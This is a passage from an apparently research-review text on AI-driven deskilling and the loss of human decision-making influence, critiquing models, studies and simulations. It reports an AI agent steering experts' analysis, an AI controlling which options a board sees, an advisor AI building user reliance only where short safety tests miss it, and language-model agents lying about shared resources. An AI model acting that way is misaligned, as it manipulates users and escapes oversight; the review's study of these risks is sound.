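In the equations, full capability with no delegation remains a stable state until K reaches 1, so there is no threshold at 0.85. Park and colleagues attribute the lower figure to random variation. In the simulation, people's skills and habits fluctuate, which can push some people across the tipping boundary into dependence.

The starting point can also produce a collapse without any randomness. Everyone begins with a capability of about 0.8 and delegates about 10% of tasks. At the baseline settings (α = 0.05, β = 0.03, γ = δ = 0.5), delegation shrinks only if human capability H is greater than K + D, the sum of the AI's capability and the share of tasks delegated. For an AI of capability 0.85, that sum is 0.95. People who delegate 10% can't reach 0.95, because forgetting cancels learning at about 0.93. They therefore delegate more, which lowers the capability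 they can reach, until they have lost the skill. If the same people started at 0.95 and delegated 2%, they would already be above K + D (0.87) and would keep their skills.

So the threshold depends on how skilled people are when the AI arrives, how good the AI is, and the AI's scope, which is the share of tasks it can do. Park and colleagues set scope at 0.7, but it appears in neither equation, so readers can't derive the 0.85 from the equations alone. A different scope would change the figures in the previous paragraph, but a population's outcome would still depend on its initial skill.

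Park and colleagues varied the other parameters one at a time and found thresholds between about 0.82 and 0.92, which suggests that the sharp drop isn't specific to one setting. But the ranges come partly from an earlier set of baseline values, and they did not vary the starting capability.

The equation does not support their further claim that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. Solving it shows that going from no capability to 0.5 would take about 92 steps, roughly as long as full delegation takes to reduce capability from 0.8 to 0.05. They estimate about 2,000 steps because they assume that learning stays as slow as it is at the very start, but it speeds up as skill returns. Dependence lasts in this model because people keep delegating, and if they stopped, they could relearn about as fast as they forgot.

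### Four rates from four numbers

To estimate the rate of forgetting, Park and colleagues took one loss from each of four fields and used the formula

β = −ln(1 − loss)/time.

| Evidence | Loss | Time | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students using GPT-4 | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session |
| Doctors using AI in colonoscopy | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.020 per week |
| Drivers using GPS | 30% | 36 months | 0.010 per month |
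| Pilots using autopilot | 38% | 240 months | 0.002 per month |

Park and colleagues calculated the rate of 0.02 per week from a loss of 21% in 12 weeks, so the rate necessarily reproduces that loss. The formula would have produced a rate for any loss. They concede that such estimates have "zero degrees of freedom", but argue that the value lies in the same equations working across very different timescales. This is not evidence for the model, because the equations could not have failed to fit. The formula also describes only simple exponential decay, and leaves out the features that make the model interesting, which are learning and the response of delegation to skill.

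The rates are also hard to compare. Park and colleagues say that they span a factor of about 25, but that figure compares a rate per session with a rate per month. Per month, the colonoscopy rate is about 43 times the pilots' rate. The main simulations use a rate of 0.03 per step, which matches none of the four, and the length of a step is not given.

Three of the four losses are not really measurements of forgetting:

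- **Students.** Bastani and colleagues let high-school students use GPT-4 while practising mathematics. As *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises the results, the students did better during practice but worse in later unaided tests than students who had practised without AI. The 17% is therefore a gap between two groups, and probably reflects how much less one of them learned. A version of the AI designed as a tutor largely avoided the harm. Park and colleagues cite this as evidence that people who keep practising can recover, but these students had suffered no loss to recover from.
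- **Drivers.** The source is a correlation of −0.68 between GPS use and spatial memory over three years. This means that people who used GPS more tended to lose more spatial memory, but it doesn't say how much the average person lost. The 30% is Park and colleagues' own conversion.
- **Pilots.** In a simulator, 38% of airline pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness. Park and colleagues treat this as a 38% fall in average capability, assuming that nearly every pilot would once have passed. A pilot who narrowly fails a test hasn't lost all of the skill, however, and the figure doesn't compare the same pilots before and after years of autopilot use.

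### Do doctors lose the ability to spot growths?

The colonoscopy study comes closest to providing the data needed for the model, because it measured doctors' unaided performance before and after AI was introduced. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that Budzyń and colleagues looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these procedures. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

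The study didn't randomize patients, so the two periods may have differed in other ways. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published criticisms: the patients differed in characteristics that affect detection, and the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking. Other measures, including the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy, showed no significant decline, which is odd if the doctors had become less skilled.

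A newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI, and measured the share of procedures in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
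|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for patients' characteristics, the inexperienced doctors did no better or worse after AI than before it. The result for experienced doctors doesn't rule out skill loss, because its confidence interval includes a fall in detection rate from 28% to about 23%. AI also hadn't improved their detection, so they may never have relied on it much.

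Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some of their patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear after doctors stop using AI.

Either way, the rate of 0.02 per week can't hold for long. Over a year it implies a loss of 65%, which would take the Polish doctors' detection rate from 28% to 10%. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced, although the doctors' growing experience could have hidden some loss.

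### Experiments with AI help

Recent randomised experiments provide better evidence of cause and effect, but over much shorter periods. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people received 15 fraction problems. A randomly chosen group could consult GPT-5 on the first 12 and get a solution just by typing "answer?". On the last three problems, which everyone did alone, this group performed worse and was less persistent. They are more likely to have got used to making less effort than to have forgotten fractions over 12 problems. Getting used to less effort is a different process from the slow decay that β represents.

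AI use may do more harm when people are learning something new. In a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin, which *Brainrot* (2026) describes, 52 novice programmers had to learn an unfamiliar set of coding tools. Those given AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they used the AI passively. They also weren't significantly faster.

Other results are milder. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports that AI greatly helped people play a game but gave them no reliable advantage when they later played alone. In this later play, those who had explained their reasoning to the AI on at least 40% of turns did better than people who had never had AI, and no group did significantly worse. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles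 did worse once it was gone, though they may have been weaker at puzzles to begin with. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that AI that withholds direct answers can prevent skill loss, but that researchers have not yet shown it leaves people better off than working without AI.

These findings are a problem for the model because it assumes that skill depends only on the share of tasks a person delegates. Under that assumption, two programmers who use AI equally often would lose the same amount of skill, even if one asks for explanations and the other only copies code.

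Studies that last longer tend to lack a control group. In a four-week study by Rani and colleagues, people's accuracy on new items just after using AI declined from week to week, but *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* points out that the study didn't compare them with people who hadn't used AI. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) followed AI use for six months, but with only 21 to 36 people at a time and no control group.

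### Fifteen countries' test scores

Park and colleagues' main test uses mathematics scores from PISA, the OECD's international assessment of 15-year-olds. They fitted the capability equation to 102 scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With α = 0.013, β = 0.004 and a factor that converts H into PISA points, the equation accounts for 94.6% of the variation in scores.

The fit doesn't use the delegation equation. Park and colleagues instead set D equal to each country's rate of internet adoption, so delegation in the fitted model never responds to skill. The tipping boundary and the threshold arise from that response, so even a perfect fit couldn't show that either exists. Internet adoption is also a poor stand-in for delegation, because pupils can go online for other reasons, such as watching football, without delegating any mathematics.

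The 94.6% is limited evidence for the model because scores differ far more between countries than they change within one. A forecast that no country's score would change would probably do well too. Park and colleagues therefore compare their model with two simpler ones using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). A lower BIC is better, and a closer fit lowers it while each adjustable parameter raises it.

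| Model | Variation explained | Parameters counted | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability equation | 94.6% | 3 | 521 |
| Exponential decay | 96.1% | 16 | 547 |
| A straight line for each country | 98.1% | 30 | 541 |

The simpler models fit more closely and have worse BICs only because they have more parameters, including a starting level for each of the 15 countries. But the capability equation also needs starting levels. It describes how capability changes, and its three parameters are shared by all countries, so they can't explain why Finland and Indonesia had different scores in 2003. The starting levels must have come from the data, but they weren't counted as parameters. Counting them would add 15 × ln(102), or about 69, to the equation's BIC, bringing it to about 590, the worst of the three.

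The timing doesn't fit well either. Internet use spread quickly after 2003, but OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* shows that mathematics scores in a fixed group of 23 member countries stayed close to their 2003 level until 2018 and then dropped sharply. Park and colleagues report that the OECD average had already fallen from 500 to 489 by 2018. Part of the difference between the two trends may come from new members joining the OECD.

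The model can be tested against the 2025 results, which were not used to fit it. If β is a rate per year, as the fit to two decades of scores seems to require, even complete delegation would lower a score of 472 by less than 6 points in three years. Between 2022 and 2025, the average across 35 OECD countries fell by 9 points, and Israel, Latvia, Malta, Serbia and Slovenia each lost more than 20. Chatbots spread during those years, so delegation may have become more harmful, in which case a rate estimated from the spread of the internet would be of little use for estimating the effects of AI.

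Park and colleagues consider other causes, including the pandemic, curriculum reform and demographic change. They reply that scores began to fall before the pandemic, and that a rival cause would have to track internet adoption across 15 countries, which wealth might do. According to the OECD's *The State of Global Education, according to PISA*, mathematics scores fell by 22 points in OECD countries between 2015 and 2025 but by only 8 elsewhere, and the two groups differ in much more than their use of technology. Park and colleagues accept that they can't establish causation.

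The OECD examines the decline in reading most closely and finds no single cause, pointing to hurried answers, disrupted lessons, absences and changing reading habits, among other things. Technology is not consistently harmful either. OECD's *International launch of PISA 2025* (2026) reports that pupils who used devices for learning at school, for up to about five hours a day, had better science results.

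### Did AI pass the threshold in 2023?

Park and colleagues place real AI systems on the model's scale by dividing each system's scores on four tests, covering general knowledge, coding, medicine and law, by the scores of human experts. They cap each ratio at 1 and average the four, which gives 0.57 for GPT-3.5, 0.86 for GPT-4 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1. The claim that AI passed the 0.85 threshold in 2023 is based on GPT-4, which came out in March of that year. Park and colleagues also discuss a lower estimate of GPT-4's performance on the bar exam, which would reduce its average to 0.83, just below the threshold.

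A ratio of test scores isn't a ratio of capabilities. The general-knowledge test offers four possible answers to each question, so someone guessing at random would get a ratio of about 0.28. Nobody has measured H on these tests, and the 0.8 at which the simulated people start is an assumption. The cap also means that the model can't represent AI that outperforms experts.

Even if AI did pass the threshold in 2023, the model doesn't predict when anyone should notice a loss of skill. Under full delegation, people's capability would halve in 35 weeks at the colonoscopy rate, but in about 173 years at the PISA rate.

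Park and colleagues describe the threshold as a hypothesis derived from their model, and say that current evidence supports the decay rates but not the collapse. Even the rates are less well supported than they say. The experiments support one of the model's premises, that people who let AI do the work often learn less from it. The other premise, that people delegate more as their skill falls, rests on indirect evidence, such as a finding that less experienced programmers accept more of an AI assistant's suggestions. The model shows how the two tendencies could combine to destroy a skill, but it gives no good reason to expect that they will, or that this would happen at 85% of human capability rather than at 60%.

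## How can a loss of collective human influence be defined and measured?

People can stop making decisions themselves while keeping the skills to make them. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to roll out a policy or discontinue it. At each of four analytical decisions, a coin toss determined which of two defensible options the agent would argue for. The specialists didn't know this, and chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. More than half felt the final recommendation was more their own than the agent's.

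Measures of employment, skill and oversight quality would all have shown no problem here. The specialists had the work and the expertise to do it, and even a perfect reviewer would have found nothing to correct because both options were defensible.

### Decisive coalitions

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) measure who decides using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. Their report, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, comes from RAND, a US policy research organisation. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) applies the same theory to the different problem of how society could control AI collectively.

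A coalition is **decisive** for a choice if its members get the option they want whenever they all agree, whatever everyone else prefers. A decisive coalition is **minimal** if it would stop being decisive if any member left. In a committee of three under majority rule, each pair of members is a minimal decisive coalition. All three members together are also decisive, but not minimal, because any two of them would be enough.

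Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their mix of people and AI systems. They also describe three ways people lose influence. Fewer people may take part in decisions (disenfranchisement), AI systems may gain a say (enfranchisement), or AI may shape which options reach the people who decide (agenda control).

### A board of nine

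Suppose a company's board has nine human directors and decides by majority. Any five of them form a minimal coalition, so there are 126 minimal coalitions.

If the company abolishes four seats because AI now does those directors' work, any three of the remaining five directors can decide, so there are 10 minimal coalitions of size three. Their number and size have fallen, but their composition hasn't changed, because every member is still a person.

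Suppose instead that all nine directors stay, but three of them always vote as one AI system recommends. Counting seats still gives 126 all-human coalitions. The metrics reflect the change only if the AI replaces those three directors in the count, as a single member with three votes. It then needs any two of the other six directors to win, which gives 15 minimal coalitions of size three. The other directors can win without it only if five of the six agree, which gives six more coalitions of size five.

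The table shows the same count for other numbers of followers.

| Directors who always follow the AI | Minimal coalitions | Those that include the AI | Size of the smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 126 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 126 | 70 | 5 |
| 2 | 56 | 35 | 4 |
| 3 | 21 | 15 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first follower changes only the composition. After that, all three metrics change, but the number of coalitions is a poor measure of how much influence is lost. The last step, from six coalitions to one, is the smallest drop in that column, yet it leaves the other four directors with no say.

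Only the composition of the coalitions shows that an AI is involved, because a board whose chairwoman had two colleagues who always voted with her would also have 21 minimal coalitions of the same sizes. Whoever sets the AI system's recommendations could control three votes without having a seat, so influence attributed to the AI may belong to a person.

The count of all-human coalitions does not capture deference by directors who follow the AI only some of the time. If three of the nine directors always follow the AI and the other six vote by coin toss, the AI's preferred option wins 89% of the time. If each of the nine instead independently follows the AI one time in three and otherwise tosses a coin, that option still wins 86% of the time. The AI has almost as much influence in the second case, but the count returns to 126 because every director sometimes votes against the AI.

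### When an AI picks the options

Now suppose that all nine directors think for themselves, but an AI picks the two options they vote on. There are three plans, and the directors rank them as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three directors** | Cut prices | Open a branch | Pay a dividend |
| **Three directors** | Open a branch | Pay a dividend | Cut prices |
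| **Three directors** | Pay a dividend | Cut prices | Open a branch |

Cutting prices beats opening a branch by six votes to three. Opening a branch beats paying a dividend by the same margin, and paying a dividend beats cutting prices. Whoever chooses which two options go to a vote can therefore decide the outcome. If the AI offers the branch and the dividend, for example, the company opens a branch, although six directors would rather have cut prices.

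Cycles like this are one of the difficulties behind Arrow's impossibility theorem. The theorem shows that no voting rule for three or more options is perfect, as the textbook chapter *Aggregation* explains. If the directors' preferences didn't form a cycle, the AI would have less power, but it could still secure any plan except the one that loses to both others.

All three metrics miss this if they cover only the vote, because any five directors can still decide between the two plans they see. To capture the AI's power, the metrics must also cover the choice of options. A plan is then certain to pass only if the AI proposes it and five directors vote for it. There are still 126 minimal coalitions, but each now consists of the AI and five directors, so their size has risen from five to six. Someone who tracked only size might wrongly conclude that the board now shares power more widely.

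The composition of the minimal coalitions does reflect the change, since the AI belongs to all of them. But it understates the AI's power, because a decisive coalition must be able to win no matter how the others vote. An AI that knows the directors' rankings in advance can get any of the three plans adopted without anyone's agreement.

This affects one of Moon and Boudreaux's proposed remedies, that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes decisions. With three followers on the board, every minimal coalition includes at least two independent directors. When the AI picks the options, every minimal coalition includes five. A minimum of two people would therefore allow both arrangements, including the one in which the AI can choose the outcome.

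### Is the end state a point of no return?

Moon and Boudreaux use their model to identify a formal end state of this process, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. They treat reaching this state as irreversible and propose monitoring how far away it is.

The board has a single minimal decisive coalition when five directors follow the AI on everything. It would also have one if every decision required unanimity, because the only decisive coalition would be all nine directors. Each director would then have a veto, so power would be spread as evenly as possible. A single minimal coalition therefore doesn't imply that power is concentrated unless the coalition is also small.

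A small group of decision-makers could consist entirely of people. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) warns that because a few companies and models are likely to dominate, a handful of people may in effect make decisions that millions used to make. It distinguishes this outcome from one in which power moves away from people entirely. A loss of collective human influence covers both outcomes, so only the composition of the deciding group can distinguish rule by an AI from rule by a few executives.

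People could also lose all their influence without reaching the end state. If five AI systems replaced the board and voted by majority, any three of them would form a minimal coalition. None of the ten possible coalitions would include a person, but no single coalition would decide everything.

In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why the end state might be irreversible. The AIs would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to take it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be expensive and complicated. Only the first reason depends much on coalition structure. If "all choices" includes the choice of who decides, nobody outside the ruling coalition can use the rules to change the rules. But five directors who follow an AI out of habit could stop at the next meeting, and the board would be back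 to 126 coalitions.

The other two reasons are that lost skills and high costs can make a return to human decision-making impractical long before one coalition decides everything. A company with only three AI-following directors might already have lost the staff it would need to run without AI. Moon and Boudreaux separately recommend assessing whether organisations could restore human decision-making, including whether they still have the expertise. That would test irreversibility more directly than measuring the distance to the end state.

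Competition can also cause losses of influence that counting coalitions would miss. The essay *human empowerment in an ai society* describes cases in which every actor loses influence at once, like countries in an endless arms race. In the prisoner's dilemma between the two insurance firms, for example, each firm could have an independent, all-human board that freely decides to drop human review. The metrics would show no problem at either firm, even though neither got the outcome it wanted.

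### What one person loses to an adviser

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, measures influence for one person and an AI that can only give advice. In each round the person follows the advice with probability ε, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. This reliance changes with use:

new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where η is how strongly the latest message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Oberman gives the example of someone who asks an AI for driving directions, finds that they are usually right and stops checking. A year later, they follow the route turn by turn and couldn't reconstruct it alone.

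Oberman's index of disempowerment is what the person could have achieved alone from the start, minus what they can expect to achieve now with the adviser. It scores both by the person's initial goals. The difference splits into three parts:

index = displacement loss + channel loss − credit for a helpful adviser.

The **displacement loss** is the damage already done to the person's situation, which would remain even if they never took advice again. The **channel loss** is what they could achieve alone from their current situation, minus what they could still guarantee at their current level of reliance if the advice were as harmful as possible. The **credit** is how much better they do with the actual adviser than in that worst case.

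Suppose a farmer's land is worth 1 to her each year, and each year counts for 90% as much as the one before, so keeping the land forever is worth 10. Left alone, she would keep it, but an AI tells her every year to sell. She follows its advice one time in ten, and if she sells, she can never buy the land back.

| | At the start | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement loss | 0 | 6.5 |
| Channel loss | 4.7 | 1.7 |
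| Index | 4.7 | 8.2 |

After ten years there is a 65% chance that she has sold her land. The channel loss is smaller by then only because she probably has no land left to lose. Her reliance stays at 10% throughout, which illustrates Oberman's result that a cap on reliance limits the channel loss but not the displacement loss.

If the AI had always advised her to keep the land, the channel loss would still be 4.7, but the credit would also be 4.7 and the index would be zero. She would have lost nothing so far, but she would be just as exposed if the advice turned bad. The index can therefore be zero even when someone depends heavily on the AI, so anyone who uses the index should report the three parts separately.

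Low initial reliance is not very reassuring either. Oberman considers an AI that earns more approval from users who rely on it. In one example, a message that builds reliance lowers approval by 0.1 at once and raises it by 0.01 in every later round. If each round counts 5% less than the one before, the gains outweigh the initial loss only after 15 later rounds. The AI's best strategy is therefore to answer plainly in 15-round sessions and to build reliance in 16-round ones. A safety test based on short conversations would miss this change in strategy.

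### Changed goals and a changing baseline

Oberman's model assumes that the person's goals stay the same, and he leaves changes in them to future work. Suppose that after a year of conversations the farmer no longer wants to farm and gladly sells. The sale is a complete loss if judged by her initial goals, even if she changed her mind after careful thought, and no loss if judged by her new goals, even if the AI manipulated her into them. Neither answer is satisfactory, and a measure that could distinguish careful thought from manipulation would need to account for how her goals changed.

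The model also leaves out people who use advice to form their own plans instead of obeying or ignoring it. For example, a driver might infer from a suggested detour that there is traffic ahead and pick a third route.

It also doesn't include any decline in what people can do alone. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* found such a decline after only about ten minutes of AI help, so the timing of measurements is important. Someone who could originally achieve 10 alone might now achieve 8 with advice and only 7 without it. Even with advice they have lost 2, but a researcher who measured the baseline today would report a gain of 1. The baseline has to come from before people start using AI, or from a comparable group that doesn't use it.

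### Collecting the data

The voting rules of most boards and parliaments are easy to find, but they show only who has a seat. To find out whose votes an AI in effect controls, RAND suggests tracking how often people override the AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI handles. Like a high approval rate, a low override rate is ambiguous, because people may simply agree with the AI.

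Herdagdelen and colleagues remove this ambiguity by using coin tosses. If people's choices change with an argument that the AI picked at random, the AI is influencing them. An auditor could hardly randomise the advice given to a real board, but could randomise advice on practice cases.

The auditor would need to look beyond the final vote, because the agent seems to have influenced the conclusion mainly by shaping the analysis that led to it. A coin toss also determined which recommendation the agent argued for at the end, but this had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant (17 percentage points, p = 0.069). In an exploratory analysis, the agent's positions on the four earlier decisions alone correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

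Measuring agenda control requires a record of the options that people never saw. Boudreaux says he writes down his own ideas before consulting an AI so that he doesn't just accept whatever it offers. A board that did the same could compare its own list with the AI's shortlist.

RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. These audits would need to cover the organisations that use the model as well as the model itself, because the same AI has some influence over a board where three members follow it and complete control over one where five do.

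Calculating Oberman's index requires a record of people's goals before they had the adviser, an estimate of what they would have achieved alone, and the rate at which they follow advice. Conversation logs, such as the 1.5 million conversations used in Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), can help estimate that rate but don't show what users would have done without AI. The channel loss is even harder to estimate because it depends on the most harmful advice a person might receive, not the advice they have actually received.

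## What have agent-based simulations added?

Most people can see how their colleagues and neighbours use AI, unlike the farmer who decided alone to take an AI's advice about her land. An agent-based model represents each person separately, which is worth the extra effort when individuals differ, when they influence particular neighbours, when chance matters, or when nobody can solve the equations.

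An example adapted from the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows why differences between people matter. In the AI version, 100 employees all check an AI's work. One stops of her own accord, a second stops once one colleague has stopped, a third once two have, and so on until nobody checks. But if the second employee waited for two colleagues instead of one, only the first would ever stop. A model of the average employee would miss this difference, because the average is almost the same in both cases.

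### Documenting and rerunning a simulation

A simulation can be harder to check than an equation because its result may depend on a detail buried in its code. *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models* (Grimm, Railsback and colleagues, 2020) updates a standard format for describing such models, named ODD for Overview, Design concepts and Details. The format covers the model's purpose and the real patterns it should reproduce, the agents and their variables, the order of events, the design concepts, the starting conditions, any input data, and the full rules. An extension called ODD+D adds human decision-making.

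The most important design concept distinguishes behaviour that the modeller imposes from behaviour that arises from the agents' decisions. If a rule makes agents copy their neighbours, the simulation is not evidence that people copy. Grimm and colleagues also warn that modellers tend to describe the story they have in mind. Their motto is "Describe what the program does, not what you think the model does."

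Rerunning a simulation shows how much its results vary by chance, but a few runs can mislead. A simulated group with a 55% chance of surviving each run would survive five runs out of five about once in twenty tries. Parameter sweeps, which repeat the simulation with different settings, show whether a result depends on the settings that were varied. They don't show whether it depends on the others, such as people's initial skill in the simulation behind the 85% threshold.

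### How does checking die out?

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates 400 agents who each face 100 tasks. For each task, an agent can work alone, accept an AI's answer unchecked, or check it. A correct answer is worth 1, a partly correct answer ½ and a wrong answer 0, and correct answers are less likely on harder tasks. Agents differ in ability and in their skill at checking.

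An agent's trust is the score it expects from the AI. The agent learns how good an answer was by checking it, but accepting it unchecked gives weaker evidence, which the model's rules bias upwards, so the agent tends to overrate the answer. It estimates each option's payoff as the expected score minus the effort, and usually picks the option with the highest estimate. An option whose estimated payoff is 0.1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked.

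In the networked version, agents also learn from their neighbours' results or opinions. A separate rule, which Biswas calls social proof, adds

s × (share of neighbours who accepted unchecked answers last time)

to the payoff of accepting an answer unchecked. Biswas varied s, the difficulty of the tasks, the AI's quality and the shape of the network, and averaged most results over 20 runs.

Overreliance, measured as the average score lost through errors in unchecked answers, depended most on task difficulty and AI quality. With a poor AI, it rose from about 0.02 on the easiest tasks to 0.38 on the hardest, compared with 0.16 on the hardest tasks with a good AI. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because even an agent who is right to trust the AI will sometimes accept a wrong answer.

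Biswas therefore prefers to measure regret, the payoff lost compared with the best available choice. Regret was highest, at 0.441, in the setting with a good AI and hard tasks. This is puzzling because accuracy there averaged 0.843, so better answers could add at most 0.157. Saved effort would have to account for the rest, but these agents already mostly relied on the AI.

Learning from neighbours made agents' trust more similar, but overreliance stayed at 0.30 to 0.31 in every type of network tested. Biswas proves a version of this result, showing that averaging opinions can't change the mean if everyone's opinion carries the same total weight. Well-connected agents did affect overreliance when they passed on opinions instead of results. It fell from 0.299 to 0.272 when the best-connected agents started out the most cautious.

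Social proof had a much larger effect. As s rose from 0 to 0.6, the share of tasks on which agents checked the AI fell from 29% to 0.2%, and overreliance rose from 0.30 to 0.52. The model's rules largely guarantee the direction of this result. With s at 0.3, an agent whose neighbours all accept unchecked answers has 20 times the odds of accepting an answer rather than checking it. The simulation doesn't test whether people respond to their colleagues in this way.

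The rules also produce a pattern that Biswas describes as emergent, in which agents who saw a poor AI's mistakes by checking ended up trusting it less (0.497) than agents who didn't see them (0.534). The upward bias in what agents learn from unchecked answers favours this result.

### Does the population tip?

The more surprising result is that the simulated population had no tipping boundary. In a simplified version that Biswas solves mathematically, the share u of agents who accept unchecked answers settles where

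u = 1/(1 + e^(−θ(su − c))).

Here c is the advantage of being careful, and θ, set at 10, is how reliably agents pick the better option. The equation can have two stable outcomes, one careful and one careless, only if θs is greater than 4 and c falls within a range, which is about 0.26 to 0.34 when s is 0.6.

In the full simulation, populations that began with high trust and with low trust reached the same end state at every value of s, and checking declined gradually. Biswas explains that differences between agents, chance, and changes in the value of care smooth out the jump. Smooth equations for a typical person, like those behind several tipping boundaries in models of skill loss, leave out these factors.

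But checking may also have had too little advantage in this setting for two outcomes to be possible. Even without social proof, overreliance was more than half its level when almost nobody checked. The simulation therefore doesn't rule out tipping in workplaces where checking has a clear benefit.

Biswas then compared three remedies, using a poor AI, hard tasks and s = 0.3.

| Remedy | Tasks on which agents check the AI | Regret |
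|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 0.22 |
| Make checking visible to neighbours | 100% | 0.07 |
| Weaken social proof by 40% | 17% | 0.20 |
| Make checking cheaper | 12% | 0.24 |

Biswas concludes that changing what people see others do works better than making checks easier. But the remedies differ greatly in strength. Visible checking adds as much as 1.0 to the payoff of checking, which equals the difference in payoff between a right answer and a wrong one. Weakening social proof removes at most 0.12 from the payoff of not checking, and making checks easier reduces the payoff lost to checking by about 0.11 on average. These two similar-sized changes raise checking by similar amounts, but only weakening social proof lowers regret. A fair comparison would give all three remedies the same strength or the same cost.

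### A simulation without people

*Do AI agents trump human agency?* (Monasterio Astobiza, 2025) addresses disempowerment more directly. Its simulation ran for 157,097 iterations with four types of artificial agent: cooperators, defectors, free riders and "super-reciprocators", which amplify cooperation. Agents reached a strong consensus at low density but fragmented and competed when crowded. Cooperation lasted only when the resource setting was at least 6. Alignment, measured as how far the agents' behaviour converged, stayed between 0.28 and 0.37.

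*When artificial agents begin to outperform us*, an essay about the study, argues that the space for human agency shrinks as artificial agents get better at alignment and optimisation. But none of the four agent types represents a person, and no agent hands a decision to another. The reported measures, such as coherence and environmental stress, describe only the artificial agents and their surroundings. The simulation could therefore have produced the same output however much control people had.

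The essay bridges this gap by calling the agents' loss of individuality under stress a "metaphor" and the simulation a "structural analogue" of AI-assisted hiring, where software narrows recruiters' discretion. But artificial agents can behave alike without reducing people's control, as identical thermostats do. The hiring example may be good evidence that AI constrains human judgment, but that evidence doesn't come from the simulation.

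### Language models as agents

The agents in those simulations follow short rules. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) instead uses language models to choose the agents' actions, on a platform called GovSim. In one of its three scenarios, five agents share a lake holding 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose their catches, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining stock then doubles, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses.

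In the simulation, five agents can fish a lake indefinitely if each takes 10 tons a month, which gives each agent 120 tons over a year. Agents that emptied the lake in the first month caught an average of 20 tons each. Most of the 15 models tested failed almost at once. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for all 12 months in 8 of 15 runs (53.3%). That rate fell to 33.3% when a greedy newcomer joined the group. Among the more successful models, groups that couldn't talk overused the resource by 22% more than groups that could.

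Piatti and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to models not predicting the effects of their actions. Reminding agents what would happen if everyone took too much extended survival by four months on average. They describe this as universalization, the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. But the reminder also told the agents the sustainable limit, so it may have helped because they no longer had to calculate it.

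The problem persists in newer models. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested eleven models in a similar game with four agents, 12 rounds and a pool worth $120. In the unequal versions, one agent moves last, after seeing what the others took. This agent is either a boss, who can take up to $30 per round like everyone else, or a king, who can take everything that is left. A third version also lets the king lie about the size of the pool. The table gives the share of five runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds.

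| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Many of the kings ruined themselves along with the other agents, which suggests that power did not simply make them selfish. An agent's payoff in each round is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everybody leaves. A king who seizes a full pool gets 40 once and nothing afterwards, but would get 30 in every round if the pool were left untouched. With a king, GPT-4o-mini's four agents earned a combined total of 42, compared with an average of 258 each as equals.

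Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain this either. When Borah asked six of the models directly to choose between grabbing everything and a sustainable strategy, each chose the sustainable one at least 92% of the time, so being able to identify the better strategy evidently didn't ensure that a model would follow it.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) simulates five agents that manage a fishery, write their own laws as short programs, and vote on them. When the fishery can't support everyone, the agents readily propose laws that remove members but almost never pass them.

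### Hundreds of agents and their users

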